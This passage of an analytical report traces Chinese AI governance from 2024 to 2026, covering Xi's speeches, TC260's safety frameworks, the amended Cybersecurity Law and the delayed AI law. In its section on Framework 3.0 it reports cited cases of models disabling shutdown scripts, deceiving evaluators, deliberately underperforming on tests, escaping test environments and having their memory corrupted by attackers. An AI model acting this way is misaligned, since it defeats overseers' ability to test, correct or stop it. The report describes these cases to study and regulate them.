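- Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. Xi had mentioned neither large language models nor general AI, and the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a specialist in computer vision.
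- Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought it unusual for such a report to give safety a whole paragraph, but concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy.

The text fits Wagner and Zhou's reading best. Xi gave risk more space and used stronger words than before, in a speech that was mainly about catching up with the United States. Emergency response would also be an odd remedy if the only worry were what chatbots write, which weakens the reading that the concern is about content. Triolo is right about the chips, but American export controls do not explain the paragraph on risk.

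The session is weaker evidence that the scientists had persuaded Xi. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested in June that the experts behind the new association might be influencing the leadership. ChinaTalk pointed to a document the association circulated in Paris, which proposed early-warning thresholds for AI that could cause a catastrophe. Xi's phrase resembles its wording, but officials had used similar language about other hazards for years, and Xi did not describe such a catastrophe.

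Nine months after the plenum, ChinaTalk observed that its promise of a supervision system had "yet to bear any substantive fruit". Xi's first known mention of AI "loss of control" came only in 2026, in a speech at the World AI Conference, according to DigiChina. In that speech, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Xi again called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

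## Action plans, safety frameworks and the promised AI law, September 2024 to December 2026

Three months after the Politburo session of April 2025, the Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It called on all countries to build a system for testing and evaluating AI risks, manage AI by category and grade, and share information about threats. The 2017 Plan had already directed officials to set up AI testing in China. The Action Plan is a diplomatic proposal and creates no duties for Chinese companies or ministries.

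The main domestic plan of 2025 was about growth. In August the State Council issued its opinions on "AI Plus" (人工智能+), a programme to spread AI through research, industry, consumption, public services and government. The State Council aims for the adoption rate of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The 2017 Plan had instead set targets for the size of the industry. On safety, the State Council repeated Xi's April call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Like the 2017 Plan, the document directs officials and does not bind companies.

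In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, described the programme as a "development flywheel" in which innovation and use drive each other. CAICT wanted a "safety core" built into the flywheel. It also acknowledged that defences against AI risks were still exploratory and that traditional management methods were hard to adapt to AI.

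### The first two Safety Governance Frameworks

The most detailed official account of those risks is TC260's Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary guide. The committee has issued a new version every September since 2024.

In version 1.0, TC260 divided the risks into those inherent in AI and those that come from using it, and proposed countermeasures. The China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted that these risks included AI becoming autonomous and trying to seize control from humans. The 2017 safety clause had nothing comparable. Concordia AI credited the framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", meaning risks from the most advanced models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described version 1.0 as more of a "declaration" of goals and principles.

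In January 2025 TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and those on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

Version 2.0 of the framework came out in September 2025 and added a third group of risks, those to society at large, including falling demand for traditional labour. TC260 also warned that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer called this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, but found the remedy unsatisfying, since TC260 only asked for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

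The passages on catastrophe were more specific than before. TC260 was concerned that extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. It proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations to guard against loss of control. Zhang and colleagues note that it also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles.

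TC260 introduced a scheme for grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and on what scale. Ten days later it invited organisations to help turn it into a formal standard. Regulators need some way to decide which systems deserve the strictest checks, and neither the 2017 clause nor the Third Plenum Decision had provided one.

Sheehan and Singer concluded that the frameworks' main audience was domestic. They based this on the standards that followed version 1.0 and on TC260's choice to release version 2.0 at China's own Cybersecurity Week, not at the United Nations General Assembly the following week. But TC260 also publishes the frameworks in English as well as Chinese, and it presented the first as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. If it had written them mainly for foreigners, they would be weaker evidence of domestic policy.

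### Xi's speech and version 3.0

On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke at the World AI Conference, which he was attending for the first time, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that he posed four "questions of the times", on living with thinking machines, security when algorithms take part in decisions, ethics, and the widening divide in access to AI. He then made four observations, listed in Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). The first was about openness and innovation. In the second, he called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to always remain under human control, but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a common Chinese complaint about American export controls.

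TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September. It had drafted the text with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states in its preface that it seeks the right answers to the four questions, and it takes its guiding principle from Xi's second observation. Xi had already called for AI to always remain under human control in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, almost a year before version 1.0. TC260's frameworks describe in more detail how that control could be lost.

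In the preface, TC260 also warns about self-improving AI. It writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve. It asks people to be vigilant about whether the speed and direction of this process will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

The chapter on risks describes how models might escape control. To finish a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that kept working after a shutdown order by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Other models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and entered real systems.

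TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. This is a problem for Chinese supervision, which depends heavily on tests before launch. Under the 2024 manual for chatbots, a company passes by showing that its model gives acceptable answers to a sample of questions. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could pass and still be unsafe.

TC260 gives the most new attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. It lists four weak points in agents: their identity and permissions, their planning, the tools they use and their memory. For example, an agent with excessive permissions might carry out sensitive operations, and an attacker might corrupt an agent's memory so that it makes bad decisions. The longest of the three appendices, at nine pages in Chinese, sets out a risk-management framework for agents.

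"Safety" (*anquan*) still covers more than the dangerous machine behaviour that concerns AI safety researchers. TC260 includes foreign export controls among the risks inherent in AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

In the chapter on principles, TC260 makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). In the same sentence, it gives development and *anquan* equal weight and calls preventing risk the framework's starting point and ultimate aim. TC260 also wants research into common rules for catastrophic AI risks, and says in the fifth principle that AI must always remain under human control.

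The phrase "first priority" is weak evidence of a new shift towards growth. It was already in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, and the Party has called development its first priority since the early 2000s. But TC260 kept the phrase while adding much stronger warnings about risk, so it evidently saw no need to rank safety above development. A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer had judged that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

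Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may follow when they manage the risks of AI products and oversee companies. Wen added that companies could win users' trust by adopting it. TC260's earlier documents worked in a similar way. The manual for chatbots was not a law either, but regulators expected companies to follow it when they filed.

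### An AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 puts AI safety supervision in a national law, which ranks above any State Council plan or ministry rule. According to the translation in Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect*, the state supports AI research, promotes the building of training data resources and computing power, improves ethical norms, "strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision", and promotes the use and healthy development of AI. Under a second sentence, the state supports using AI for cybersecurity.

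A University of Hong Kong translation has "security supervision" instead. The Chinese is 安全监管, the same four characters that translators of the 2017 Plan disagreed on. The case for "security" is stronger here because the whole law is about cybersecurity.

The state is the subject of every verb in the article, which requires nothing of companies, names no regulator and sets no penalty. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* interpreted the article as a sign of continued attention to AI that added no binding duties, and as part of a strategy of amending existing laws instead of passing a separate one. Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* traced the support for industry to the 2017 Plan and "AI Plus", and linked the provisions on risk to regulators' growing awareness of threats described in version 2.0 of the framework.

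Article 20 may matter more later, because it could help provide the legal basis a ministry needs for new rules on AI safety. The University of Hong Kong said companies would probably face requirements for safety assessments, algorithm filing and ethical review.

### The promised AI law

The State Council first announced plans for a separate AI law in 2023, "quietly" and a few months after ChatGPT's release, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The government later gave the promise less prominence, then renewed it.

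| Date | Speaker or document | Position on the law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council's legislative plan | A draft AI law is among the bills being prepared for the legislature |
| May 2024 | State Council's legislative plan | The same |
| May 2025 | State Council's legislative plan | No draft AI law; only "legislative work" for the healthy development of AI |
| March 2026 | Justice minister He Rong | Faster study of legislation on AI and other fields |
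| 31 July 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Faster progress on "the AI law" |
| 3 November 2026 | NDRC | Faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation |

Analysts took the 2025 omission to mean that China had paused comprehensive legislation. The lack of an official draft for at least a year afterward supports that reading, but later events also show that the government had not abandoned the idea.

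Both recent promises came from the NDRC, the economic planning body. Its July statement, reported in Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026), put faster innovation first, then wider use, and the law last. Its spokesman, Jiang Yi, compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. In a fuller account, Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, Jiang also spoke of monitoring risks and dealing with AI's effects on the economy and jobs. These remarks suggest a law meant to support the industry as well as restrain it.

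In the broader November statement, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the commission would sum up China's experience of governing AI and build the main pillars of a legal system for it. The NDRC also wanted faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, with safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported these remarks on 4 November, noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

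Two days later the Standing Committee ended a session at which it adopted several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctica. None was an AI law, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), but the committee ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. China had still not adopted an AI law by early December.

In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University gave a reason for the delay. They argued that AI's risks differ so much between industries that a general law could easily be too vague. The approach they described was to regulate particular sectors first and pass a comprehensive law once conditions allow. They also wanted the rules on algorithm filing and security assessment raised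 to a higher legal rank when appropriate, to make them easier to enforce. Their priorities covered the next three to five years, so they did not expect the legal framework to be finished soon.

Some of this sector-by-sector work is under way. In August 2026 the justice minister presented the legislature with a draft revision of the traffic law that would create a safety system for self-driving cars, the *People's Daily* reported. The 2017 Plan had asked for faster work on such rules. Provinces and cities are also experimenting with AI legislation. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a state news magazine, described this local legislation as exploratory work for a more forward-looking national system of laws on AI safety supervision. The article thus treated that system as still to be built in October 2026, more than two years after the Central Committee had called for one.

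### Supervision in practice

The clearest effects on companies in 2026 came from narrower rules. In *What the West has not understood about AI safety in China* (Financial Times, November 2026), Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described a new regulation on companion chatbots, which officials feared could lead users to harm themselves. Chinese technology companies told Sacks that they were worried about complying, and some had withdrawn their AI agents from app stores. The regulation concerns harm to individual users, not the loss of control that TC260 warns about.

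Courts supervise AI by ruling on harm after it occurs. Sacks reports that in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court ruled that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injury or damage from the systems' use, with examples ranging from self-driving to price discrimination. Lower courts have sided with workers who sued after losing their jobs to AI. Government-linked academics have proposed going further by making AI providers prove that they were not responsible for a harm.

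The state also tests models. In November 2025 CAICT published an evaluation of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. One concern was whether people without professional skills could get a model to write complete code for a cyberattack, according to Zhang and colleagues. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, which appears to describe the same tests, stressed that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against such misuse. CAICT is a research institute, so a bad result does not by itself keep a model off the market.

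The think tank behind the tests that Concordia AI described had also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Version 3.0 of the framework, published less than a year later, discusses the danger at much greater length. Concordia AI, which does its own monitoring of advanced models, reported in *AI Safety in China* in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

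### Catastrophic risk and the limits of binding rules

Zhang and colleagues argue that Chinese authorities now recognise AI as a possible source of catastrophe but have not required developers to act on that risk. Their best evidence of this recognition is the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 TC260 issued a guide to handling emergencies in generative AI services, with four levels of severity and procedures from preparation to recovery. The plan directs officials rather than developers, and the guide is advisory.

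They identify prevention as the gap, and want regulators to require tests for dangerous capabilities and make developers commit in advance to protective measures if a model crosses a set threshold. Chinese organisations have tried versions of this voluntarily. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to test their models before release, and five more joined an updated pledge in 2025. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" that trigger extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release.

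The 2026 documents support Zhang and colleagues' view. Version 3.0 has far more on models escaping control but is voluntary, while Article 20 is legally binding but mentions supervision only in general terms. China does not yet have the comprehensive law that might combine Version 3.0's detail with legal force.

Sacks objects to the cruder view that American researchers want to protect humanity while China protects only the Communist Party. Western commentators use this view to argue against new safeguards in the United States. Sacks accepts that Party control is central to Chinese regulation and that the review before a chatbot's launch is mainly about censorship. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as a tool of "cognitive warfare" that threatened the country's political and ideological security. But a report linked to the CAC that month covered risks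 ranging from attacks on power and health systems to catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It called for monitoring and for evaluation before deployment.

The companion-chatbot rules and the court ruling support Sacks's objection, since it is hard to explain either as protection for the Party alone. They are weaker evidence that China has policies against catastrophe, because the documents that address catastrophe do not bind developers. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said more cautiously that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it".
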